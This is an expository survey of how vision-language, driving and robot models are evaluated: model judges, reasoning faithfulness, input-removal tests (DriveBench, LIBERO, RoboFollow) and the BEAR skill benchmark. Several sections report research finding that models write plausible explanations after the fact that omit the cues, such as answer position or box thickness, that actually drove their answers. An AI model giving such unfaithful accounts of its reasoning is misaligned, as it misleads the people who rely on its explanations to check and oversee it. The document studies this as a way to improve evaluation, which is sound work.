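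In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can identify the kind of error, which is closer to what PCA-Bench needs. They took questions with images from existing benchmarks and had GPT-5 insert one error into an otherwise sound chain of reasoning. After several rounds of expert checks, 1,997 chains remained. The judge is given the image, the question and the chain, and must classify the error as one of visual perception, knowledge, understanding of the question or reasoning.

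| | Correct error type |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, the best of 12 models | 66.7% |
| Human experts, lower result | 76.2% |
| Human experts, higher result | 89.5% |

Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's score fell to 61.4% when the judge could also answer that there was no error. Every chain contained an error, so the test doesn't measure how often a judge finds fault with sound reasoning. Shi and colleagues also found that models were more likely to answer an original question correctly if they had correctly diagnosed the error in its reasoning chain. A judge without a reference answer may therefore be least reliable on the questions it would get wrong itself.

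Plausible explanations can make it harder for model judges to catch wrong answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question and a candidate answer. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. When the same answers came with step-by-step reasoning, they rejected only 28.6%. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 11.7% instead of 23.3%. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, but did not clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient towards wrong answers. Telling the judges to decide conservatively helped on average, but the effect varied. Under persuasive explanations, it raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered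 InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

These results don't apply directly to PCA-Bench, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues gave the judge a reference answer. In PCA-Bench, GPT-4 is given the correct action, so a persuasive response should rarely get it to accept a wrong one. The cognition score is more vulnerable to persuasion, since the judge has to decide whether a free-form argument agrees with the reference reason. Even with all the anchors, the small Qwen judges scored responses too generously.

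Showing GPT-4 the correct action may also make it more lenient about the reasoning behind a correct choice, since it gives all three scores in one reply. This would particularly affect lucky answers. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), which tests reasoning about images that contain text, gives its judge reference steps for the reasoning but doesn't reveal whether the final answer is correct. A program scores the answer separately. PCA-Bench could similarly have GPT-4 score perception and cognition with the chosen and correct actions removed.

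### Reasons written after the choice

Even a perfect judge can score only what the model wrote. The Genuine PCA Score therefore assumes that the written reason is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model made its choice. A model biased toward "slow down" could choose that action first, then cite the snow to justify it, and still earn all three points.

There is some evidence that models settle on answers early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of text-only language models just before the written reasoning began. On most tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When Cox and colleagues shifted the internal activity in the direction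 the classifier had learned, the models often changed their answers. For most combinations of model and task, they did so far more often than after equally large shifts in unrelated directions.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 18 models that take images, by cutting off each model's reasoning after every step and asking for an answer at that point. The models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly reinforced it.

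How much the later steps helped depended on the model and the task. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, Qwen3-VL models trained for multi-step reasoning became steadily more accurate as they used more of their reasoning, while the ordinary versions changed little. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was high from the start and barely changed for most models. PCA-Bench may be more like ScienceQA, because Chen and colleagues suspect that its questions need little step-by-step reasoning.

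A model that settles on a choice before writing out its reasoning may still have chosen for the right reason. A driver can see snow, decide at once to slow down and then truthfully give the snow as the reason. Evidence of early commitment shows that the written reasoning did little to produce the choice, but it doesn't show whether the model chose because of what it saw.

Experiments on driving models test more directly whether the written reasoning affects the action. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out their reasoning and then plan the car's path. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, whereas removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot. Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not drive the plan.

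*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) raises an objection to this inference. Song and colleagues compared models trained with and without reasoning, which shows whether learning to write reasons improves planning. But a particular model might still follow the reasons it writes. Testing that requires changing the written reasons while keeping the model and scene the same.

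*CausalDriveBench* (2026) ran an experiment of this kind, inserting reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into the same scene. The models planned nearly identical paths whenever they had either the camera images or the record of the car's recent motion. The inserted reasons had no measurable effect on AlpaMayo-1.5 under any condition, and they affected OpenREAD slightly, but only when it didn't have the images.

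This is strong evidence that those models' explanations don't cause their driving, but it is weaker evidence about PCA-Bench. The driving systems are vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, and *CausalDriveBench* concludes that they produce the reasoning and the path in parallel. A model in PCA-Bench names its action in words at the end of its explanation, so the explanation probably has more influence on the action. However, leaving the written reasoning out of the training examples hardly changed PCA-Bench action scores.

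Models that include pieces of the image in their reasoning have a related problem. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the visual and textual parts of such reasoning and measured how much the answers changed. They concluded that the visual part was not faithful, and attributed this to training that rewarded models for including visual material whether or not it was correct.

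### Facts that go unmentioned

A model can also use a fact and leave it out of its explanation. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested this with 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the correct answer and one with a cue pointing to the wrong one. The cues ranged from obvious ones, such as a written hint, to subtle ones, such as a thicker box around one object or its position on the left or right. If a model's answer followed the cue in both versions, the cue had presumably influenced it, and GPT-4.1 checked whether the explanation acknowledged this.

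Models trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, often acknowledged written hints but almost never acknowledged the thickness of a box or the left-right position. The other models acknowledged almost none of the cues. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention cues that seem reasonable to rely on. In a test with photographs of birds, all the models said at significant rates that they had used the background to tell water birds from land birds. With photographs of celebrities, many mentioned gender, but none acknowledged using it to predict hair colour.

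This is a problem for the Genuine PCA Score because models rarely mention a preference for one answer position when they explain their choices. In a separate test with text-only models, Balasubramanian and colleagues made the first option correct in every worked example. The models rarely acknowledged this pattern's influence, even those trained for reasoning. Similarly, a model tested on PCA-Bench that picks option A out of habit won't normally say so. If it then writes a sensible justification, its choice still counts as genuine.

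Longer explanations don't solve this. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added misleading text hints to problems that the models could solve from the image alone, and the hints consistently influenced the answers. Reasoning-trained models mentioned the hints more often, but some of their long, fluent explanations seemed to be based on the image when the answer had come from the hint.

A model may also leave out a fact that was a good reason for its choice. Suppose it slows down because of the snow but writes only that it is best to be careful. It earns no perception point, so its sound decision counts as luck under the Genuine PCA Score. The score can therefore be too high or too low, and the gap between it and the action score doesn't show which error is more common.

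### What a stated reason is still good for

A stated reason can help find errors even if it did not produce the choice. If a car slows down in a snowstorm but the response describes a clear, dry road, anyone can check that the description is wrong. It would mislead a passenger or an engineer who relied on it, whatever caused the car to slow down.

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separated the steps of a model's explanation that describe the image from those that reason about it, and had other models check the descriptions against the image. When a description was wrong, the original model rewrote that step. This reduced the share of wrong descriptions while preserving the accuracy of the final answers. More reliable explanations are useful in themselves, but if correcting a description usually leaves the answer unchanged, the description may not have determined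 the answer.

Contradictions in an explanation can also warn of an influence that the model does not mention. Balasubramanian and colleagues found explanations that reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other. These were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. They were less common with visual cues, which models also acknowledge least.

A low score on PCA-Bench is more informative than a high one. If the action is correct but the perception score is 0, the response is worth checking again. Scores of 1 for perception, cognition and action show only that the model gave an acceptable explanation of its decision, and it may have composed that explanation afterwards.

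### Changing the image

Researchers can test whether something in an image influenced a model's choice by removing it and asking again. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this for eight open models, using an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs. The researchers measured how far the removal shifted the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and whether its explanation mentioned the object. If explanations mention the objects that influence answers, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a larger shift.

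They did, but only weakly. The table shows the average correlation between the two on each set of questions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Question set | Explanation before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, everyday knowledge | 0.200 | 0.303 |
| SNLI-VE, whether an image supports a statement | 0.129 | 0.264 |

Explanations written after the answer had higher correlations than those written before it, for all eight models on both sets. This supports the view that an explanation written after a choice can still describe what influenced it. PCA-EVAL prompted models for the description and reasoning before the action, which is the order that had lower correlations here.

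Part of the difference may be noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor reproduce 500 images without removing anything. They tested only one model, Qwen3.5-9B, this way. With the explanation first, its average shift was 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed, so more than half of the shift occurred even when the content stayed the same. With the answer first, the figures were 0.035 and 0.096. Such random shifts would weaken any correlation, and they were relatively larger when the explanation came first.

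Applied to PCA-Bench, the method would add a second version of the snow question, showing the same road without snow. Evaluators could then compare the two responses.

| | Model now keeps driving | Model still slows down |
|---|---|---|
| It had mentioned the snow | The snow probably influenced the choice, as stated | The model may have added the reason afterwards, or something else in the scene was enough |
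| It had not mentioned the snow | The model probably used the snow without saying so | The choice was probably a default |

If the rest of the response is acceptable, the Genuine PCA Score treats both cases in the top row as genuine and both in the bottom row as lucky. The edited image distinguishes the two cases in each row. It also creates a question that a model should get wrong if it always chooses to slow down.

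People would need to check the edits. In an audit of 141 image pairs from the object-removal study, 87.9% had a correct edit and description. Snow is harder to remove than a backpack because it covers the road, changes the light and hides the lane markings. Slowing down might also still be the right choice on the edited road, for example before a bend, so annotators would have to write a new answer and new anchors for each edited image.

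## DriveBench and RoboFollow: right choices made without the image or the instruction

Researchers can remove a whole input, such as all the camera images or the instruction, instead of editing one object out of an image. If a decision depends on an input, removing it should change the decision in at least some cases. The test doesn't use the model's explanation, so it can detect lucky answers even when the model gives a plausible reason for them.

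Most of these experiments compare success rates rather than individual decisions. A model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly with the images and a different 60 without them. Equal scores therefore show that the images didn't help overall, but the model may still have used them.

### DriveBench: driving questions with black images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to driving. The paper's benchmark, DriveBench, takes its 1,261 questions from DriveLM, an earlier collection about recorded street scenes. The questions cover 200 moments from these recordings, with images from up to six cameras on the car.

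| Task | Questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 400 | Is the object at a given position going ahead, turning left or turning right? |
| Prediction | 61 | Will the object be in the car's path? |
| Planning | 600 | Which actions could lead to a collision? |
| Behaviour | 200 | How fast is the car itself going, and where is it steering? |

Half of the perception questions and all of the behaviour questions are multiple-choice. Xie and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and two models trained for driving, with clean images, with 15 kinds of image damage (such as fog, darkness, water on the lens and failed cameras) and with completely black images. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

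The table gives the accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, in per cent.

| | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
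| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Humans | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |

On the perception questions, four of the seven models did about as well with black images as with clean ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 50% both times because it always answered "going ahead", which is correct for half of the questions. Even with clean images, no model scored more than 10 points above that. Humans, who answered questions on 15 of the 200 moments, got 93.3% right. I think the comparison with humans is the stronger evidence.

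 The photographs contained the information, and the models got little out of it.

The other three models lost 20 to 37 points on perception, but this doesn't prove that they were using the images well. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B fell below the 33% expected from random guessing, so losing information can't be the whole explanation. They may have switched to a default answer that is less often correct, or declined to choose, which would be reasonable with a black image but scores zero.

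GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open questions on a scale from 0 to 100. With black images, GPT-4o's score fell only from 75.8 to 73.2 on planning and from 51.3 to 49.1 on prediction. Other models did much worse without images. Qwen2-VL-72B's prediction score, for example, fell from 49.4 to 5.6.

### How a model can answer without seeing

One perception question concerns an object at (480, 520) in the image. Given a black image, a model reasoned that this point is near the centre, that the object is probably a vehicle on the road and that it is most likely going ahead. The model reached this correct answer using only the coordinates and general knowledge of traffic.

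Xie and colleagues measured how much the coordinates helped Qwen2-VL-7B by replacing them with a red box drawn around the object. With the red box on a clean image, accuracy was 56.0%. Blacking out the image also removed the box, and accuracy fell to 50.0%, the score for always answering "going ahead". With coordinates and a black image, accuracy was 56.5%, so the model did about as well from the coordinates alone as from seeing the marked object.

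Advice that suits almost any road often scores well on planning questions. When asked which actions could lead to a collision, GPT-4o named sudden acceleration and lane changes, and recommended a steady speed and clear signals. The grader gave this answer 87 points out of 100.

The uneven distribution of answers adds to the problem. In the original DriveLM data, the answer to about 78.6% of the behaviour questions is going straight ahead, so a model trained on the data can score well by learning the most common answer. DriveLM-Agent, one of the two driving models, reached 95.6% on DriveLM's perception questions with images and still got 90.7% when Xie and colleagues set its visual features to zero. They balanced the answers better in DriveBench, but deliberately kept "going ahead" as the most common one because it is common on real roads.

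Xie and colleagues conclude that unbalanced answers and weak metrics had made driving models look more reliable than they were. DriveLM-Agent scored far higher than the other models on prediction under metrics such as ROUGE-L, which count the words an answer shares with a reference. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B overtook it when a language model graded the same answers, which suggests that DriveLM-Agent's training had mainly taught it the expected format. Grades from a language model also depend on the information the grader is given. In their example, one answer received 86 points when the grader had only the scoring rules and the reference answer, 65 when the question was added, and 60 when a description of the object was added too.

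The DriveBench paper recommends balanced data and graders that take the driving situation into account. A better grader would help with the open-ended questions, but not with a multiple-choice set in which the same option is correct half the time.

The results come almost entirely from DriveLM. On a second dataset, where four models had to predict driving actions, black images lowered Phi-3.5's F1 score (which penalizes missed and wrongly predicted actions) from 29.1 to 15.4. Two other models also dropped to 15.4, so all three probably defaulted to the same predictions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a later benchmark, USB, that extends the approach to unstructured driving situations with 20 kinds of disturbance and scores both decisions and reasoning.

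### When the scene gives away the task

For a robot, the instruction can be the redundant input. Suppose a table holds one cup, and every training demonstration with this table shows the robot lifting the cup. When told to "pick up the cup", the robot will succeed even if it ignores the instruction, because it can infer the task from the scene.

With a cup, a bowl and a plate on the table, the robot may have to lift the cup, lift the bowl, put the cup in the bowl or put the cup on the plate. If the four tasks are equally common, a robot that ignores the instruction can succeed at most a quarter of the time.

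Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this difference with scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. The single cup gives 0 bits, and the four equally common tasks give log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If 85% of the demonstrations showed the robot lifting the cup and each other task had 5%, the entropy would be about 0.85 bits. A robot that ignored the instruction and always lifted the cup would then be right 85% of the time, although all four tasks would still be possible.

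The effect is clear on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Guo and colleagues calculated the entropy of its four suites, and Fang, Feng and colleagues ran three vision-language-action models on them with and without the instruction in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). The table combines both sets of results, with success rates in per cent.

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
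|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene entropy, in bits | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 0.20 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5, without | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0, with instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0, without | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so a robot without the instruction can succeed on about one task in ten. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both succeeded at about that rate. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without the instruction as with it, so its 98.4% success rate with the instruction is not evidence that it can follow instructions.

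### RoboFollow: scenes that require the instruction

Guo and colleagues built RoboFollow so that a robot could not infer the task from the scene alone. It has 75 training tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, with 50 demonstrations each. The tasks share six starting scenes, four with 16 tasks each, one with seven and one with four. The scene entropy is 3.78 bits, compared with an average of 0.88 for LIBERO. A robot that ignored the instruction could succeed on at most one task per scene, or six of the 75.

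The tasks cover spatial relations, object properties, constraints on movement, and simple logic such as "if A, do B, otherwise do C". The objects are mostly blocks, balls, cylinders and bowls, and every movement needed in the tests also appears in training. Guo and colleagues wanted failures to reflect misunderstood instructions more than clumsy movements, so they give an Intent Score for going after the right target in the right way and a separate Execution Score for completing the movement.

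The tests have four levels. In one training task, the robot has to pick up the block to the right of the red ball.

- **L0** keeps the familiar scene and instruction.
- **L1** keeps the instruction but swaps the red ball with a green one, so a different block is now correct.
- **L2** keeps the scene but identifies the original block in a new way, as the one to the left of the red cylinder.
- **L3** changes both the scene and the instruction.

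The nine systems are seven vision-language-action models and two world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Guo and colleagues trained each one further on all the demonstrations. The table shows the Intent Scores of five systems, averaged over the four kinds of task.

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 36.1 |
| ACoT-VLA | 92.7 | 46.5 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
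| π0 | 93.6 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| Motus | 67.7 | 29.7 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1 | 22.4 | 22.3 | 22.0 |

The most extreme result came from the spatial tasks, where six of the nine systems had an Intent Score of exactly 0 at L1, including π0, which had scored 98.2 at L0. A system choosing blocks at random would sometimes pick the right one, so a score of 0 suggests that the robots kept reaching for the position where the correct block had been in training.

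Guo and colleagues also ran π0.5 with an empty instruction. Its completion rate at L0, averaged over the four kinds of task, fell from about 90% to 6%. This removal test shows that π0.5 depends on the instruction, but the changed scenes show that the instruction often triggers a memorised movement without the model identifying the object described.

The training data partly explain this. Objects moved by only one or two centimetres between demonstrations of the same layout, so "the block to the right of the red ball" and "the block at this spot" always described the same block, and the demonstrations gave no evidence of which meaning was intended. More varied layouts might teach the intended meaning, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this. Doubling the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 raised π0.5's scores on the object-property tasks at every level, but left the gap between L0 and L2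 at about 55 points.

Understanding the scene well did not guarantee a high Intent Score either. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects and their positions. But when Guo and colleagues connected it to a module that produces movements and trained the combination on the object-property tasks, its Intent Score was 67.9 at L0 and 6.3 at L1.

A small trial on a real robot gave a similar result. The robot, controlled by π0.5, succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on training instructions and 6 of 40 on new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of the new tasks may have been harder.

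### Removing an input or changing it

A blank input is unlike most models' training data, so a drop in success may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. *DeRail* (2026) replaced the camera images of robot models with a constant average image. Success fell to nearly zero and the robots moved erratically or repetitively, even though objects in LIBERO stay in almost the same places, so a memorised movement could often have worked.

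How much a model appears to need the image also depends on how the image is removed. DriveLM-Agent kept 90.7% accuracy when Xie and colleagues set its visual features to zero, but only 64.9% when they made the pixels black.

Removing only part of the input keeps it closer to what the model was trained on than removing all of it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) degraded the instructions for π0.5 in steps. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the success rate was 97% with the original sentence, 82% with only its content words, and 7 to 12% with gibberish or no instruction.

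Researchers can also train a model without the input, so that testing without it matches training. In *TurboVLA* (2026), removing language lowered average success on LIBERO from 97.6% to 68.5%, with the largest drop on the Goal suite. In driving, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* notes that Song and colleagues' models could still plan well after training without images. Such results show that a model can solve a task without an input, but a model trained with that input may still use it.

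Unchanged answers can also be misleading, because a model may reasonably fall back on a default. "Going ahead" would be a driver's best guess about how an unseen car was moving, and DriveBench's perception questions don't offer "cannot tell" as an option. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage. Some models replied that they could not determine the answer, which lowers the score but is safer than a confident guess if a car will act on the answer.

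Changing the input so that a different action becomes correct avoids both problems. If a red light becomes green, for example, the image is still ordinary, but a model that always stops now gets the answer wrong.

Removing a model's instructions and changing them can give opposite impressions of how much it depends on language. Without instructions, π0's average success on LIBERO fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, which makes it look more dependent on language than OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5. Fang and colleagues then gave the models new instructions for other feasible tasks in the same scenes. π0 completed the new task in 9.6% of runs and the old training task in 45.0%, so its drop without instructions did not mean that it would follow different ones.

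Some of those failures may reflect a lack of skill, since the models had little or no practice at the new tasks in these scenes. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes. Average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do some of the new tasks they had failed, but the familiar object had diverted them from those tasks.

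*Instructions Before Actions* (2026) combines both kinds of test for driving. It keeps the camera images at a junction fixed and gives the model each legal manoeuvre in turn as an instruction, then no instruction. The score for following an instruction is the improvement over the model's behaviour without one, so a model that would have turned left anyway gets no credit for following "turn left".

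## BEAR and VSP: testing skills separately and then in sequence

Removing or changing an input can show that a decision depends on it, but not where a failed decision went wrong. To find where, *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides household tasks into 14 skills and tests each with its own questions. The benchmark was first posted in October 2025 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Most of its 4,469 items test a single skill. It also has 35 recorded episodes from simulated homes, which test several skills in sequence.

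### Fourteen skills

Qi and colleagues illustrate the skills with a robot rinsing a cup. The robot has to keep track of what it has done and choose what to do next (task planning). It has to work out where the tap is, which side of the robot it is on and how to get there (spatial reasoning). It then has to find the tap in the image, first roughly by drawing a box around it, then exactly by pointing to the handle. Finally, it has to choose the movement that turns the tap on (trajectory reasoning).

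The planning and spatial questions pair a video with multiple-choice options. In the trajectory questions, the options are coloured arrows drawn on an image. For pointing, the model gives coordinates, which are correct if they fall on the object. For bounding boxes, the score is the area that the model's box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

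| Skill | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to an object | 40.6 | 70.0 | 95.5 |
| Pointing to an object described by its position | 27.1 | 63.7 | 92.0 |
| Pointing to a part of an object | 34.4 | 54.9 | 93.5 |
| Box around an object | 22.7 | 41.1 | 83.0 |
| Box around an object described by its position | 11.8 | 32.6 | 77.0 |
| Box around a part of an object | 20.2 | 35.2 | 82.0 |
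| Recalling the steps of a task | 43.7 | 59.7 | 87.5 |
| Choosing the next action | 46.0 | 61.0 | 92.0 |
| Movement of a robot gripper | 42.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 |
| Movement of a human hand | 35.4 | 67.3 | 94.0 |
| Movement of an object | 30.7 | 49.7 | 89.0 |
| Locating an object in a room | 60.9 | 72.3 | 94.5 |
| Planning a path | 33.3 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
| Direction of an object from the robot | 31.0 | 47.0 | 88.5 |

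GPT-5 had the highest overall average of the 20 models, at 52%, compared with 89% for people. These averages combine success rates, box overlaps and the episode score, so they are not the share of questions answered correctly. The human figures come from five people who answered a sample of 40 questions per skill.

Some of the low scores on boxes probably reflect trouble with the answer format more than poor perception. Qi and colleagues found that writing out their reasoning first helped several models give coordinates in the required format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.7 when it had to answer immediately and 14.5 when it reasoned in writing first. Overall, written reasoning made little difference, raising GPT-5's average by less than one point.

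### Putting the apple in the sink

In one episode, the robot has to wash an apple and place it on a blue plate. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis*, an ICML presentation by Qi and colleagues, shows the questions for this episode. There are six questions about the part in which the apple goes into the sink.

1. **Next action:** Should the robot put the apple in the sink, turn on the tap or go to the blue plate?
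2. **Location:** Is the sink opposite the refrigerator, near the coffee machine or under the window?
3. **Path:** Should the robot turn around, left or right to get to the sink?
4. **Direction:** Is the sink in front of the robot or behind it, and to the left or the right?
5. **Pointing:** Which of three coloured dots marks the sink?
6. **Trajectory:** Which coloured arrow shows the movement that puts the apple in the sink?

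Each of these questions except the one about direction also has the option "none of the above". The episode continues with more questions, starting with what to do next. It counts as a success only if the model answers every question correctly.

This rule makes success much harder than the score for any one step suggests. If a model has success rates p₁, p₂, …, pₖ on k steps and its errors are independent, it completes the whole episode with probability

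S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

If a model completes each of six steps 80% of the time, S is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 95% per step, S is 74%. The model needs about 89% per step to complete half of such episodes.

As with perception, cognition and action, the real figure will be higher than the product if errors tend to fall in the same episodes. The product is exact if each factor after the first is the success rate on that step in episodes where all earlier answers were right, but separate skill tests cannot measure those rates.

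GPT-5 completed 14 of the 35 episodes, or 40%. Multiplying its separate scores for the six skills in the apple example, using those for whole objects and robot grippers, gives only about 5%. Other episodes may have fewer steps, but this cannot explain the difference, because the six scores average 61%, and at that rate even two independent steps would both succeed only 38% of the time.

Either GPT-5's errors were concentrated in certain episodes, or the questions in the episodes were easier than the separate ones. The second explanation is plausible because the model must produce coordinates in the separate pointing test, but only chooses between three dots in the episode. The episodes also use simulated rooms, while most of the separate questions use real photographs and videos. A skill score therefore applies to a particular kind of scene and answer format, and the score for the same skill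 within a task may be quite different.

The human score of 92.5% for the episodes probably counts single questions, because it equals 37 out of 40 and no whole number of episodes out of 35 gives that percentage. Someone who answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, with independent errors, would complete a six-question episode about 63% of the time. That would still be well above GPT-5's 40%, but the gap would be less than half as large.

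### Each step starts from a correct position

The episodes are recordings of people steering a simulated robot with a keyboard. Qi and colleagues made more than 50 recordings, kept 35 and wrote questions about those. The model's answers don't change the recording. If the model answers "turn left" when the sink is on the right, the next question still shows the operator's view after turning right.

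The questions are also worded as if earlier steps had succeeded. The second question is about the sink even if the model has just chosen to go to the plate, and the seventh is worded as if the apple were in the sink. The released code, *BEAR Benchmark*, lets researchers connect their own models through an interface that passes on only the text and images of one question at a time. A model tested this way has no access to its earlier answers, so reordering the questions would not be expected to change its score.

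The episode score therefore measures whether a set of answers are all correct, not whether a robot could recover from a mistake. A robot that turned the wrong way might see a wall and turn back, but in BEAR the wrong turn alone makes the episode a failure. However, a robot that stopped a metre short of the sink might not be able to make a movement that was correct from the operator's position. Success in a closed-loop test could thus be higher or lower than the episode score.

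Errors are easier to locate with the fixed recording than in a closed-loop test. A wrong turn cannot make later answers wrong, so each mistake comes from the step where it occurs.

### How Qi and colleagues classified the errors

A wrong answer to a pointing question doesn't show why the model got it wrong, so Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out its reasoning and sorted its failures by what the explanations contained. They classified 54.8% of the errors as perceptual and 22.4% as reasoning errors. In the episodes, 88% of the failures came from perceptual and spatial skills.

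The detailed error categories differ by skill. When GPT-4o had to choose an arrow for a robot gripper, 52% of its errors came from misjudging where an arrow led, 25% from picking out the wrong object and 20% from confusing the arrows' colours. When it had to choose the next action in a task, 58% of its errors came from misunderstanding what was happening in the video. Forgetting earlier events and making things up accounted for 17% each.

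This is more specific than a success rate, but the boundary between perception and reasoning is often unclear. For example, GPT-4o said that a red arrow pointed right when it did not. Qi and colleagues classed this as an error in reasoning about direction, but it could equally be an error of perception. When asked to draw a box around a person, GPT-4o replied that it could not identify or recognise people. They counted this as a failure to identify the object, although the model had probably declined because of a privacy rule.

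The percentages have problems too. For questions about the order of past steps, the four categories add up to 118%, so either some answers fell into more than one category or the figures contain a mistake. For boxes, Qi and colleagues examined only answers that missed the target completely. The classification also depends on explanations that may not show how the model reached its answer, as the experiments on written reasoning found.

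The 88% figure is less informative than it appears, because most steps in an episode test perceptual or spatial skills. In the apple example, the last five of the six questions do, if choosing a movement counts as spatial. Errors spread evenly over all six questions would therefore put 83% of the failures in that group. The sample is also small, since GPT-4o failed only 24 episodes when answering directly and 23 when writing out its reasoning.

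The analysis covers only one model, from 2024. GPT-5 does much better at pointing and choosing movements but only moderately better at locating objects in a room, so its errors are probably distributed differently.

### BEAR-Agent: adding the missing abilities

If poor perception causes most of the failures, better perception should prevent many of them. Qi and colleagues tested this with BEAR-Agent, a system that lets a model write short programs to call visual tools. The tools detect objects, estimate depth and extend the arrows in trajectory questions. The model can also keep notes and build a map of how objects in a scene relate to each other.

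| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with BEAR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing to an object | 70.0 | 84.1 |
| Movement of a robot gripper | 67.0 | 84.6 |
| Choosing the next action | 61.0 | 71.7 |
| Direction of an object from the robot | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Planning a path | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Locating an object in a room | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Complete episodes | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| Overall average | 52.2 | 61.3 |

The average rose by 9 points. Giving GPT-5 three worked examples instead raised the average by only about 3 points, so familiarity with the questions doesn't explain the whole 9-point gain. The largest gains were in pointing, bounding boxes and trajectories, which fits the diagnosis.

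But BEAR-Agent adds more than perception. Its prompt includes advice on solving the questions and knowledge about movements, such as which way to turn a bottle cap. The arrow tool is also tailored to the test, because it extends an arrow that the researchers drew on the image so the model can see whether the arrow reaches the target. A robot's camera image has no such arrows. The gain in choosing gripper movements may therefore overstate how much the tools would help a robot decide where to move.

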